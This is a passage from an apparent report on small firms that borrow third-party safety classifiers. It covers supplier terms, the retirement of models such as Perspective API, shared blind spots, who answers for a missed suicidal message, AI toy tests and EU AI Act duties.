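Recent harmless messages are easy to find, and a rise in false alarms shows up in the queue. Misses are harder to find because they never reach the queue. With a threshold of 0.5, the company's original table implies 40 serious messages among the nearly 99,000 that the filter passed, or about one in 2,500. Among messages scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about one in 150 is serious, so staff will find misses much faster by reading a sample from just below the threshold than by reading passed messages at random. They will not find the misses that the model gave very low scores. Those usually come to light through a complaint,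 a phone call or a later message from the same person, and each one belongs in the fixed set.

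## What does the supplier promise, and what happens if it withdraws the model?

The debt-advice company can reset its threshold when a supplier changes a safeguard model, but it can't prevent the change or keep a hosted model running after the supplier withdraws it. The notice it gets and the losses it can recover if the model fails depend on the supplier's terms, which most small firms accept with a click.

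### Warranties, caps and indemnities

In its May 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will work broadly as its documentation describes. Otherwise it supplies them "as is" and doesn't guarantee that they will meet a customer's needs. The warranty gives little protection to a company whose filter has missed a suicidal user, because OpenAI lists the harm categories in its moderation guide but doesn't promise to catch any particular share of messages. The agreement also makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether the output suits its purpose.

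If OpenAI owes the company money, it will in most cases pay no more than the company paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months. A company that rents its chat model from OpenAI for $300 a month could recover up to $3,600. If the company rents its chat model elsewhere and uses only OpenAI's free moderation endpoint, its cap is zero. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the January 2026 edition has the same 12-month cap.

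The indemnities could cost the company far more. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs if an outsider sues. OpenAI promises to cover the company against claims that OpenAI's services infringe somebody's intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, extend this indemnity to its models' output, but again only for intellectual property. In return, the company promises to cover OpenAI against claims related to the company's application or its users' content. If a user's family sued OpenAI over a message that the filter missed, OpenAI could ask the ten-person company to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. The 12-month cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the company's liability is potentially unlimited even though the service is free.

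AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a safeguard service called Bedrock Guardrails. Its liability cap also equals 12 months of fees, but counts only the fees for the service that caused the problem, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Aggregate liability cap at 12 months fees paid*. If a company spends $500 a month with AWS, including $20 for guardrails, the cap would be $240 if the guardrails failed. Paying for a safeguard model therefore buys very little financial protection. ConductAtlas lists clauses of this type on 281 of the 343 platforms it follows, so a small company is unlikely to avoid them by switching supplier.

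Developers of open-weight models promise even less. The Apache 2.0 licence of gpt-oss-safeguard excludes all warranties and nearly all liability. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which also cover Gemma-based models such as the safeguard model ShieldGemma, exclude liability even for direct losses. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), which applies to Llama Guard 4, excludes liability for lost profits and indirect losses but not for direct losses. This advantage is small because users of Llama Guard must also indemnify Meta against any third-party claim related to their use, which Google's terms do not require.

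| Safeguard model | Usual limit on what the supplier owes | How the company can lose it | Can the company keep one version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | All fees paid to OpenAI in 12 months | OpenAI retires the model, normally with six months' notice | Yes, until OpenAI retires it |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Fees for that service in 12 months | AWS ends the service, normally with 12 months' notice | It can choose a tier |
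| gpt-oss-safeguard, downloaded | Nothing | It deletes its own copy | Yes |
| Llama Guard 4, downloaded | Direct losses only | Meta ends the licence after a breach | Yes |
| ShieldGemma, downloaded | Nothing | Google ends the licence after a breach | Yes |

Many of these exclusions apply only as far as the law permits, and a court may set some of them aside.

### What the company may do with the model

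The gpt-oss models come with the lightest conditions. OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* for them requires only that users obey the law. Meta and Google each have a policy that forbids certain uses. Meta also requires a company whose service contains a Llama model to display "Built with Llama" prominently, for example on its website. This is easy to do, though a debt-advice company might not want its clients to read it.

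OpenAI's hosted services have stricter rules. Customers may not let minors use them without a parent's or guardian's consent, so the homework app's company would need that consent before sending children's messages to the moderation endpoint. With some exceptions, customers also may not use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's. A company that wants to train its own replacement classifier on stored OpenAI scores should check this clause first.

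The free endpoint has limits on volume too. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists a limit of 5,000 requests a day for the free tier and 10,000 for the first paid tier. The debt-advice company would need about 6,700 requests a day to check every message and reply, so it would need the paid tier even though the checks are free. Both tiers also have a limit of 10,000 tokens a minute, which is enough for 20 checks of 500 tokens. The company averages fewer than five checks a minute, but a busy evening could exceed the limit, and its software would then have to queue messages or let some through unchecked.

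### How long a fixed version lasts

A company can ask OpenAI's endpoint for a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, instead of "omni-moderation-latest". This is called pinning, and it keeps the company's scores from changing when OpenAI releases a new model. The dated version is the only one currently listed, so a company that pins it today isn't missing a newer one.

Pinning a version delays a change of model but doesn't prevent it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company told customers on 28 April 2025 that it would retire text-moderation, its previous moderation model. On 27 October it shut down three versions together: the latest, the numbered "007" and the one named "stable". Customers who had pinned a version got the same six months' notice as everyone else. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance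 requires a faster retirement.

The agreement gives customers a limited right to leave over smaller changes. If an update materially reduces what a service can do, OpenAI emails customers, who then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract with 30 days' notice. A ten-person company would struggle to test a new model in that time. If the model's recall fell on messages about debt, OpenAI might not send the email at all, since it is unlikely to know about the drop.

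With some exceptions, AWS promises longer notice, at least 12 months, before it ends an important function that a customer is using. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, customers can choose between a Classic tier and a more capable Standard tier, and can use that choice to decide when to adopt new features. Choosing a tier gives weaker protection than pinning a dated version, because AWS does not promise in that document that the model behind a tier will never change.

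### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API is the clearest example of what happens when a supplier withdraws a widely used model. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 after a collaboration with Wikimedia. It scored each comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. It also scored comments for threats, insults, profanity and attacks on identity. The service was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages.

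Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues also found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training text.

Small communities could use Perspective without a programmer. Discourse, a maker of forum software, offered a plugin that sent posts to it. If a draft scored above a threshold (the instructions suggested 0.85), the plugin prompted the writer to confirm that they wanted to post it. The plugin could also scan private messages and flag published posts for moderators, with a suggested threshold of 0.9 for flagging.

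Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the end date for Perspective. Jigsaw says AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and it is turning to new challenges. It offers users no direct help moving to another service, and only mentions that other tools inspired by Perspective exist. It kept handling access requests until February 2026, so existing users had at least ten months to prepare. That is more notice than OpenAI gave users of text-moderation, but OpenAI had a successor ready on the same platform.

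The few reactions on Discourse's own forum are calm. One administrator asked whether forums could switch to general language models and whether there was a roadmap, and was told to use Discourse's AI features. Another participant had already recommended these because each community can adapt them to its own needs. A third had tried Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, found it inadequate and wrote, "I do not have a toxicity tool except this API". That participant was advised to try a newer Gemini. These posts can't show how most forums coped, and communities that simply lost their filter had little reason to write.

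Switching also takes more work than those replies suggest. A language model that follows written instructions may not return a score, and then the forum can't reuse its old thresholds of 0.85 and 0.9. The forum has to write the instructions, test them on its own posts and usually pay for each post it checks.

### Undisclosed changes

Perspective's users had trouble long before the shutdown. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users pin a version and without publishing a list of changes. Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not cover all of them there. The model also read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation. A forum post that turned abusive after about 90 words could have been scored as harmless.

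An earlier test by Pozzobon and colleagues, which the study cites, shows how much retraining could change scores. They took a public collection of prompts that Perspective had scored and rescored it with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. On a forum with similar text and a fixed threshold, flags would have roughly halved, and the moderators could easily have concluded that the community had become friendlier.

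Hartmann and colleagues accept that retraining was reasonable, because slurs and coded insults change. The harm came from retraining the model without telling anyone. They conclude that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools, with numbered versions, open weights and training data, and funding from several institutions so that no single one can end the service by leaving. They also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions it gave its data labellers.

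This is sound advice for a research field, which needs results from 2019 to be comparable with results from 2026. But a debt-advice company needs a filter that works this month, and it can't fund shared infrastructure. Their recommendation to prefer open-weight models with clear version numbers is more practical for such a company. They are too harsh in describing OpenAI's moderation endpoint as a single name for a changing model with no fixed version, since OpenAI does list the dated version. They are right that the endpoint recreates the conditions that made people depend on Perspective, because it is free, easy to connect and controlled by one company.

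### Hosted service or downloaded weights?

A company that downloads a model avoids a sudden shutdown. The Apache licence is irrevocable, so a company with a copy of gpt-oss-safeguard can use it as long as it has a machine to run it. Meta and Google can end their licences if the company breaks the terms, and the company must then delete its copies. Google also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", although it is hard to see how Google could reach a file on somebody else's computer.

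The drawback is that none of the three licences obliges the developer to fix the model. If illegal lenders start using a new word for their loans, or someone publishes a trick that gets messages past the filter, the downloaded copy will keep making the same mistake until the company replaces it, whereas a hosted service may improve without the customer doing anything. All three licences allow the company to modify the model, but a ten-person firm does not have the means to do so.

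Renting an open-weight model from a host is a useful compromise. Some hosts have already retired versions of Llama Guard, but a company can rent the same weights from another host or run them itself. No other host can offer a proprietary model once OpenAI or Jigsaw closes it. After moving an open-weight model, the company should test it again on its fixed set of labelled messages, since hosts sometimes compress models to save money.

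Non-profit suppliers don't necessarily keep their services running longer than commercial ones. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators on the fediverse (the network of independently run social media servers that includes Mastodon), closed its content classification service in 2025 for lack of money. Jigsaw closed Perspective despite having Google's backing. A small company can't predict either kind of closure from the quality of the model.

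The debt-advice company can prepare for a withdrawal with little effort. Nobody can score texts with a hosted model once it is gone, which is why Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts. The company can do the same on a small scale by scoring its 1,100 labelled messages with the old model and storing the results. It can also run the old and new models side by side during the old model's last month and compare their results message by message, as it would after an upgrade.

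### Do companies that share a model share its blind spots?

If two companies use the same version of a model with the same threshold, they will miss the same messages. Suppose ten services each use a filter with a recall of 80%. Each misses one harmful message in five, so the total number of misses is the same whether they share a model or use ten different ones. But the chance that a given scam message would pass all ten filters is one in five with a shared model, compared with 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, with ten unrelated models. When the model is shared, a fraudster who finds wording that works on one forum can use it on all ten, and a person whose way of writing confuses the model will be missed wherever they ask for help.

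Perspective had blind spots of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. It also flagged African-American English too often and missed implied hate. Any forum that relied on it was exposed to these errors. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because a flaw found by one user can be fixed for everybody. In an early evaluation, Jigsaw found that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. It published the result and ran a public competition on the problem, which few commercial suppliers would do.

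It is harder to say whether different models share blind spots, but some have a common origin. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on three datasets that Jigsaw released for competitions, so a forum that replaced Perspective with Detoxify would keep much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Some researchers have used Perspective's scores both to label training data and to grade the resulting models. A model that had copied Perspective's mistakes would score well on such a test.

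Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about this loop rests on qualitative evidence and a literature search. They did not measure how often different products fail on the same messages. Models from different suppliers can share a gap, but they don't always. In Kang and colleagues' finance test, OpenAI's and Microsoft's services shared a gap that IBM's model did not have. Policy-reading models remove one source of common error by letting each company write its own definitions, but companies that use the same model still share its weaknesses in applying those definitions.

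The debt-advice company can measure how often the two models it is considering miss the same messages. Suppose each model misses 20 of the company's 100 labelled serious messages. If their mistakes were unrelated, about four messages would get past both, and the two together would catch about 96. If 15 get past both, the pair catches only 85, which is five more than either model alone, and the second model adds its own false alarms.

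## When a borrowed classifier misses a case, who could have prevented it?

A user of the debt-advice chatbot asks about a letter from a court, then writes that his family would manage better without him. The safeguard model doesn't flag the message, the chatbot replies with tips for repaying a credit card, and nobody at the company sees the conversation.

A party could have prevented this miss only if it controlled something that needed changing, knew or could easily have learned that it needed changing, and had the skill and staff to change it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite a similar principle from the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that holding a party accountable makes sense only if it has both knowledge and control. When a company borrows a safeguard model, one firm may have the knowledge while another has the control.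 Who could have acted depends on why the message got through.

### Four causes of the same miss

A classifier may miss a message because the supplier's taxonomy has no category for it. Llama Guard 4, for example, has no clear category for a man's message that his family would manage better without him. The debt-advice company was best placed to prevent this miss. Before launch, it could have compared the published definitions with the messages it needed to catch, then added a written policy or a second model for hints of suicide. Meta could have defined its self-harm category more broadly, but it could not have known that a debt adviser would use the model to look for people in danger.

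A model may miss a message even when the right category exists. Suppose the company uses a policy-reading model, and its policy is to flag any user who suggests that others would be better off without them, but the model doesn't flag the man's message. The developer was best placed to prevent this, because it can add such messages to the training data and the company can't. Testing might not have revealed the weakness, because a model could catch all 30 test messages and still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. Even the developer could only have made such misses rarer, since every classifier misses some messages.

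Sometimes these two causes are hard to separate. OpenAI's category for self-harm intent requires the speaker to express an intention, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a hint counts. The company would say that the model failed, and OpenAI could reply that the message fell outside the category.

The classifier may have missed the case because the host upgraded the model and the company's threshold no longer suits its scores. For example, the old model would have scored the message at 0.56, above the threshold of 0.5, but the new one scores it at 0.44. The host was best placed to prevent this, because it knew the date of the upgrade and could have told every customer in one email. Without that email, each customer has to keep checking for itself, and if a thousand customers each spent five minutes a week on it, they would spend 83 hours a week in total. Customers can't learn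 when to check from a general warning that scores may change, such as the one in OpenAI's guide. Once the host has announced the date, only the company can choose a new threshold, because it has the labelled messages.

Finally, the check may have returned an error. OpenAI lets a company request a reply and its moderation scores in a single call. The chat model writes its reply whatever the scores are, and if the check can't be completed, the company's software receives an error in place of the scores. A programmer might write code that blocks only flagged messages. In JavaScript, a common language for web software, a missing flag counts as "not flagged", so the man's message would pass unchecked.

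The employee or freelancer who wrote that code was best placed to prevent the miss. OpenAI's guide explains how to test for an error, and its examples in Python, JavaScript and Java stop the program when one occurs, though the Ruby examples just print the result. If half a percent of the debt-advice company's checks failed, 500 messages a month would go through unchecked, and on average one of them would be serious. Blocking all 500 would leave many people without an answer about a payment date. The software could instead retry the check after a few seconds and, if that fails too, show a helpline number and pass the message to staff.

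A capable chat model might also have recognised the hint and asked the man how he was, so the model's supplier could have helped, as could whoever at the company wrote the model's instructions. An output check would have made little difference, because tips for repaying a credit card are harmless in themselves.

All four causes look the same to the user. The company can tell them apart only if its software records, for every check, the score, the threshold, any error, and the model version if the host reports it.

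| Cause | What the record shows | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| No category | A score below the threshold, or "safe" | Two people read the supplier's definitions and find none that fits |
| The model failed | A score below the threshold, or "safe" | Two people find a definition that clearly fits, and stored test messages score as they did before |
| Stale threshold | A score below the threshold | Stored test messages score differently from when the company set the threshold |
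| Failed check | An error, or nothing | The record is enough |

### Should the deployer answer for every miss?

One view is that the deployer should be held responsible whatever caused the failure, because it chose the safeguard model, sees the traffic and profits from the chatbot. It is also the only party that can have a member of staff contact the man.

The argument that a company is responsible because it chose the classifier is convincing when the classifier had no category for the missed case, since the company could have read the definitions. The argument is much weaker when a definition covered the case but the model failed to apply it. To choose well, a company has to be able to compare models, and published tests include too few examples of indirect hints of suicide to show which models catch them.

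The company also sees less of its traffic than the argument assumes. Every message passes through its software, but nobody has time to read them all, so staff see mainly what the filter flags. The company's profit is a good reason for it to help pay for the harm it causes, but doesn't show that it could have prevented that harm.

Interviews suggest that even large companies often take third parties' compliance on trust. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 people in AI-related jobs in Ireland and the UK. Ten described having to rely on "blind faith" that third parties were complying with the rules, and nine of those ten worked for companies with at least 1,000 employees. Only three interviewees saw the AI provider or product developer as accountable for the system.

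The only interviewee from a company with 10 to 50 employees was not among the ten, so the interviews don't show that a ten-person firm depends even more on trust. The researchers also recruited people through their own professional networks and asked about AI in general, so the interviews provide little evidence about how small firms choose a safeguard model.

### Should the developer answer instead?

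One argument for holding the developer responsible is that only the developer knows what data the model was trained on, and normally only the developer can fix the model. The developer's fix also helps every customer, whereas a deployer's workaround helps only that deployer.

But the developer doesn't know how each customer uses the model, and if the model is open-weight, it may not even know who the customers are. Holding it responsible for every miss could also do more harm than good. Suppose 1,000 companies like the debt-advice firm use a free model with a recall of 80%, and together they receive 200,000 serious messages a month. The model catches 160,000 and misses 40,000. If the developer were held responsible for all 40,000, it would probably withdraw the model, and companies that couldn't replace it would then miss every serious message.

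It is more reasonable to hold the developer responsible for a miss when its definitions and published results gave customers good reason not to expect one. If the developer says that its model recognises indirect hints of suicide, but its internal tests show that the model misses half of them, customers should be able to hold the developer to its claim. If the developer says plainly that the model recognises only direct statements, a company that relies on the model to catch hints has made its own mistake.

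### Dividing responsibility

Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. They write about regulated firms, such as banks, that use AI agents to carry out tasks. In their scheme the regulated firm keeps the main responsibility, but regulators also look at the developers and other suppliers who shaped the risk. (Microsoft, a large AI supplier, helped to fund the work.)

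This approach fits the missed message better than holding one party responsible for everything, because it gives a different answer for each of the four causes. The serious objection is that it could leave the man's family with nobody to turn to. The company could blame the host, the host could blame the developer, and the developer could say the company chose the wrong threshold. The family has none of the records it would need to settle the argument.

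Keeping the deployer as the first to answer partly solves this, because the family deals with one company, which then seeks the supplier's share from the supplier. But under the usual liability caps and indemnities, a small company would recover very little, so a rule meant to divide responsibility could leave the deployer with nearly all of the cost.

A party can owe an explanation without being at fault, and its duty doesn't cancel anyone else's. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that a workable scheme has to settle "who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances". The debt-advice company owes the man's family an account of what happened, even if the developer caused the miss. The developer owes the company an account of how the model handles such messages, and the host owes its customers notice of changes.

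*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) offers a theory of when a company can hand over responsibility along with the work. It distinguishes where a task is carried out from where somebody reviews the result, signs it off and defends it afterwards. New technology makes it easy to move the task to another company. Whether the responsibility can move too depends on how hard it is to check the result and how far a contract or a profession's rules allow the transfer.

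A community forum can treat a spam filter as an ordinary purchased part, because anyone can see whether it works and little is lost if it doesn't. When a classifier is used to recognise people at risk of suicide, misses are hard to find, and a client will still hold the company that gave the advice responsible. On this theory, the debt-advice company can borrow the classifier, but it should keep the records, do the human review and make the final decision itself.

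Hydari and Muzaffar also describe what they call rule debt, which builds up when a company moves its rules into an AI agent's instructions without assigning an owner, keeping a version history or recording tests. Filters can easily build up the same debt. For example, a programmer might set the threshold at 0.5, write a policy for hints of suicide and then leave. Two years later, nobody would know why the policy excludes messages about a dead relative.

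The theory comes with examples from fields such as auditing and medicine, but no data. It also predicts where firms will find it worthwhile to keep responsibility, which may not be where responsibility should lie. For example, a company could have good commercial reasons for having nobody do the checking.

### How far each company can see

Responsibility is also hard to divide by knowledge because the parties often know little about one another. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) used the term "accountability horizon" for this problem. *Position is Power* (2025) describes it as structural, since companies can see only part of their supply chains and it is therefore hard to tell how each one's contribution shaped the result. The paper applies the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message. Several companies in a chain can each add instructions,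 but each sees only its own.

Safeguard models have the same problem. LionGuard 2, the Singaporean classifier, depends on an OpenAI model. If the debt-advice company rented LionGuard 2 from a host, it would see the host's price list and perhaps the classifier's documentation. It might not realise that a change at OpenAI could shift the classifier's scores, and OpenAI would not know the company existed.

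Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm may not know about a risk that arose further up the supply chain. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, as a developer might with poor results on indirect hints. The supplier may not know either, perhaps because it never tested the model on messages about debt. Or the risk may come from the way two parts work together, as with the stale threshold, where neither the new model nor the old threshold need be faulty by itself.

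Cen and colleagues argue that mapping the links between organisations is a necessary step towards accountability, because it can show where regulators would have most effect. Hosts of safeguard models could give customers some of the most useful information without such a map, by telling them which model version answered each request and when it will change.

Customers at the end of the chain have the least information. In November 2026 the BBC tested an AI plush toy sold in the UK for children as young as three. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a journalist asked the toy to define "sexual". It apparently misheard her, said it was sorry she was feeling this way, and told her to call the emergency services. This was a false alarm rather than a miss, and nobody knows whether a separate safeguard model caused it. The BBC asked the website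 that sold the toy, people in the industry and companies it thought might be the maker, but never found out who made it, which left nobody to explain or fix the reply.

### What recorded incidents show

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on which companies are involved when AI causes harm. The study collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and checked whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that later occurred. It did this by comparing the incidents with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. Filings from both before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents. In half of these, the company involved did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the event.

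A language model read each incident record and the news articles the record cited, then named the companies in up to three roles. The deployer used the AI system in the way that led to the harm. The provider developed the system and offered it under its own name. The upstream provider supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. The model had to support each answer with an exact quotation, or answer "unknown" if it found none.

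The model had to identify the failed component before naming its supplier as the upstream provider, because the product in the headline may not be the part that failed. If the deployer had built that component itself, the model named the deployer as the upstream provider too.

These rules would give much the same answer for the missed message as the four causes do. The debt-advice company would be the deployer and, since it offers the chatbot under its own name, probably the provider too. If the safeguard model failed, its developer would be the upstream provider. If the company's code ignored an error, the company would also be the upstream provider. But the rules work only if somebody has reported which component failed. In 2018, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 Amazon workers went to hospital. The study could identify the deployer, Amazon, but not the robot's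 maker, which wasn't named in the articles.

A second language model independently labelled a sample of the incidents. The two models agreed closely on providers, with scores from 0.86 to 0.92 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less on deployers, with scores from 0.66 to 0.84. So even with a full set of articles, it can be hard to tell who was using the system.

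The main results exclude upstream providers, and including them added only 53 incidents. That count covers only incidents that could be matched to the filings of an SEC-registered company, so it isn't evidence that borrowed components rarely fail. OpenAI, for example, was not in the sample, but it is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no registered provider or deployer. Small private companies such as the debt-advice firm are therefore missing from the comparison. The databases also depend on press coverage, which small companies seldom get.

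In one result that bears on the accountability horizon, companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, but in 24% of those where they only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about faulty products, which can miss risks specific to AI, and note that providers can change a system's behaviour without telling deployers. The gap fits the idea that deployers see less of the risk, but part of it may reflect who the providers are, since they include large AI companies whose filings discuss many kinds of AI risk. The study also measured what companies told investors, not what they knew or could have prevented.

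### FoloToy's teddy bear

One AI toy helps show how control is divided. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The report describes Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the toymaker FoloToy. Kumma ran by default on OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o, but owners could choose another model.

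On the default setting, Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It gave detailed steps for lighting a match when running on a Mistral model, so not every bad answer came from OpenAI's model. The bear tended to avoid sex and drugs early in a conversation, but The National (2025) reports that it discussed sexually explicit topics in depth in some conversations longer than ten minutes.

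OpenAI told PIRG that its policies require companies using its models to keep minors safe. It also said it gives companies some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG couldn't establish whether toymakers had to use those tools, or whether they did. The case therefore shows a company relying on a larger firm's model, but it doesn't show that a borrowed safeguard model missed anything, since the toy may not have used one.

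FoloToy could have found the problem before selling the bear by talking to it for 15 minutes. The other toys also suggest that FoloToy had a good deal of control and could have done better. Curio, an American company that lists OpenAI among the firms that may receive children's data, sold a toy that refused most of the questions about dangerous objects. The comparison is rough because PIRG couldn't tell which model Curio's toy used.

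OpenAI had some control too. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies within about a week of the PIRG report. FoloToy said it was suspending sales and starting a safety audit, but AFP found the bear still on sale at the same price. According to FoloToy's website, the bear now ran on a chatbot from a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. A supplier can quickly withdraw its own model, but it can't stop a customer from switching to another supplier. FoloToy changed the toy after its audit, according to The National.

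To see what suppliers could have known in advance, PIRG then applied for access to models from five AI companies, according to Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models, or whether the product was for minors. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

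OpenAI replied that it has strict policies, acts against companies that break them and runs classifiers to help protect minors. RJ Cross of PIRG countered that AI companies were leaving child safety to "unvetted third parties and walking away". Cross has a point, because a supplier that doesn't ask about children can't give a toymaker special attention. But a question on a form wouldn't have made the bear safe, because a careless toymaker could answer it truthfully and still never test a long conversation.

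Miko 3, a robot for children aged five to ten, may be closer to the debt-advice company's situation. Murray and colleagues cite a Google case study that seems to imply that Google's Gemini model helps provide the guardrails for Miko's products. The robot deflected many of the testers' questions, but with the user's age set to five, it said that matches might be in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace. If Gemini screened that answer, the borrowed safeguard missed it. It is also possible that Miko's rules didn't cover matches, or that the check never ran.

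Neither the toy tests nor the incident study identifies a case in which a borrowed safeguard model was solely to blame, but this is weak evidence about how often that happens. A journalist or a consumer group can hear what a toy says, but only the company's records show whether a safeguard model checked the answer, what score it gave and where the threshold was. A company that has just failed to detect that a client was suicidal has little reason to publish those records.

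## Who is legally responsible in the European Union?

Legal responsibility depends on what went wrong and who is complaining. The AI Act sets duties that companies must meet before anything goes wrong, and regulators enforce them with fines, but it gives a bereaved family no right to compensation. The family would have to sue under the Product Liability Directive or its own country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025. The Digital Services Act governs forums and other services that store what their users post. Suppose the debt-advice company is based in the EU and has to work out how each of these laws applies to it.

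### Provider or deployer?

Under the AI Act, the debt-advice company is a provider as well as a deployer. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes.

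The company is the chatbot's provider because it built the chatbot from a rented chat model, its own instructions and a borrowed safeguard model, and put its name on the result. The Act calls such a company a "downstream provider", since it builds a system around a model that somebody else may have made. The company also runs the chatbot itself, which makes it a deployer too. A firm that places another company's finished, branded chatbot on its website is normally only a deployer.

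A hosted safeguard service is probably an AI system too, because it infers a prediction from the text it receives. If so, its supplier is the provider of the safeguard, and the debt-advice company is both the provider of the chatbot and the deployer of the safeguard inside it.

Most of the Act's duties apply to a provider only if its system is high-risk, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* (2026) lists the areas in which a system can be high-risk, including education, employment and access to essential services. This last area is the closest to debt advice, and it covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A chatbot that explains a creditor's letter doesn't do this, but the company would be assessing creditworthiness if it began selling lenders a score for each user. The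 homework app could be high-risk if schools used it to grade pupils.

The Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026. According to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *AI Act Update*, the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence how regulators judge a system.

If the chatbot is not high-risk, the company has only a few duties. It must tell users that they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) date this duty from 2 August 2026. The company must also make sure that the chatbot's text carries a machine-readable mark showing that AI generated it, and will probably rely on the chat model's supplier to do this. Finally, it must help its staff learn about AI. The Act does not require an ordinary chatbot to recognise a suicidal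 user, and it sets no minimum recall for a filter.

### New dates and relief for small firms

The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Its main effect was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. They were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

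| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking, for systems already on the market before August 2026; ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for areas such as education and essential services |
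| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as toys |

The original Act already let small providers of high-risk systems simplify their technical documentation and run a quality management system in proportion to their size. The amendments extend the simplified documentation to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms. Small and medium-sized companies with no partner or linked companies can now also meet parts of the quality management rules in a simplified way, an option previously reserved for microenterprises. The Act already capped small firms' fines at the lower of two figures. For most breaches these are €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €30,000. Most of this relief concerns high-risk systems, so the debt-advice company gains little from it today.

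The ban on sexual images addresses safeguards more directly than anything else in the Act. It covers AI systems designed to make such images and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. The European Parliament and Council list guardrails and content filters among the possible measures, and consider measures adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

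A small company with a photo-editing app might rely entirely on a third-party filter to meet this test. It would still be the app's provider, so a regulator would expect it to show that the filter worked. The supplier's general assurance probably wouldn't show much about this particular app, and the company would need its own test results. The ban treats deployers more leniently. A shop that uses the app for lawful pictures does not violate the ban, even if the provider left out the filter.

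### What suppliers must tell their customers

Article 25 of the AI Act divides responsibility along the supply chain, but only for high-risk systems. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The debt-advice company would meet the third condition if it bought a general chatbot and turned it into a credit-scoring tool.

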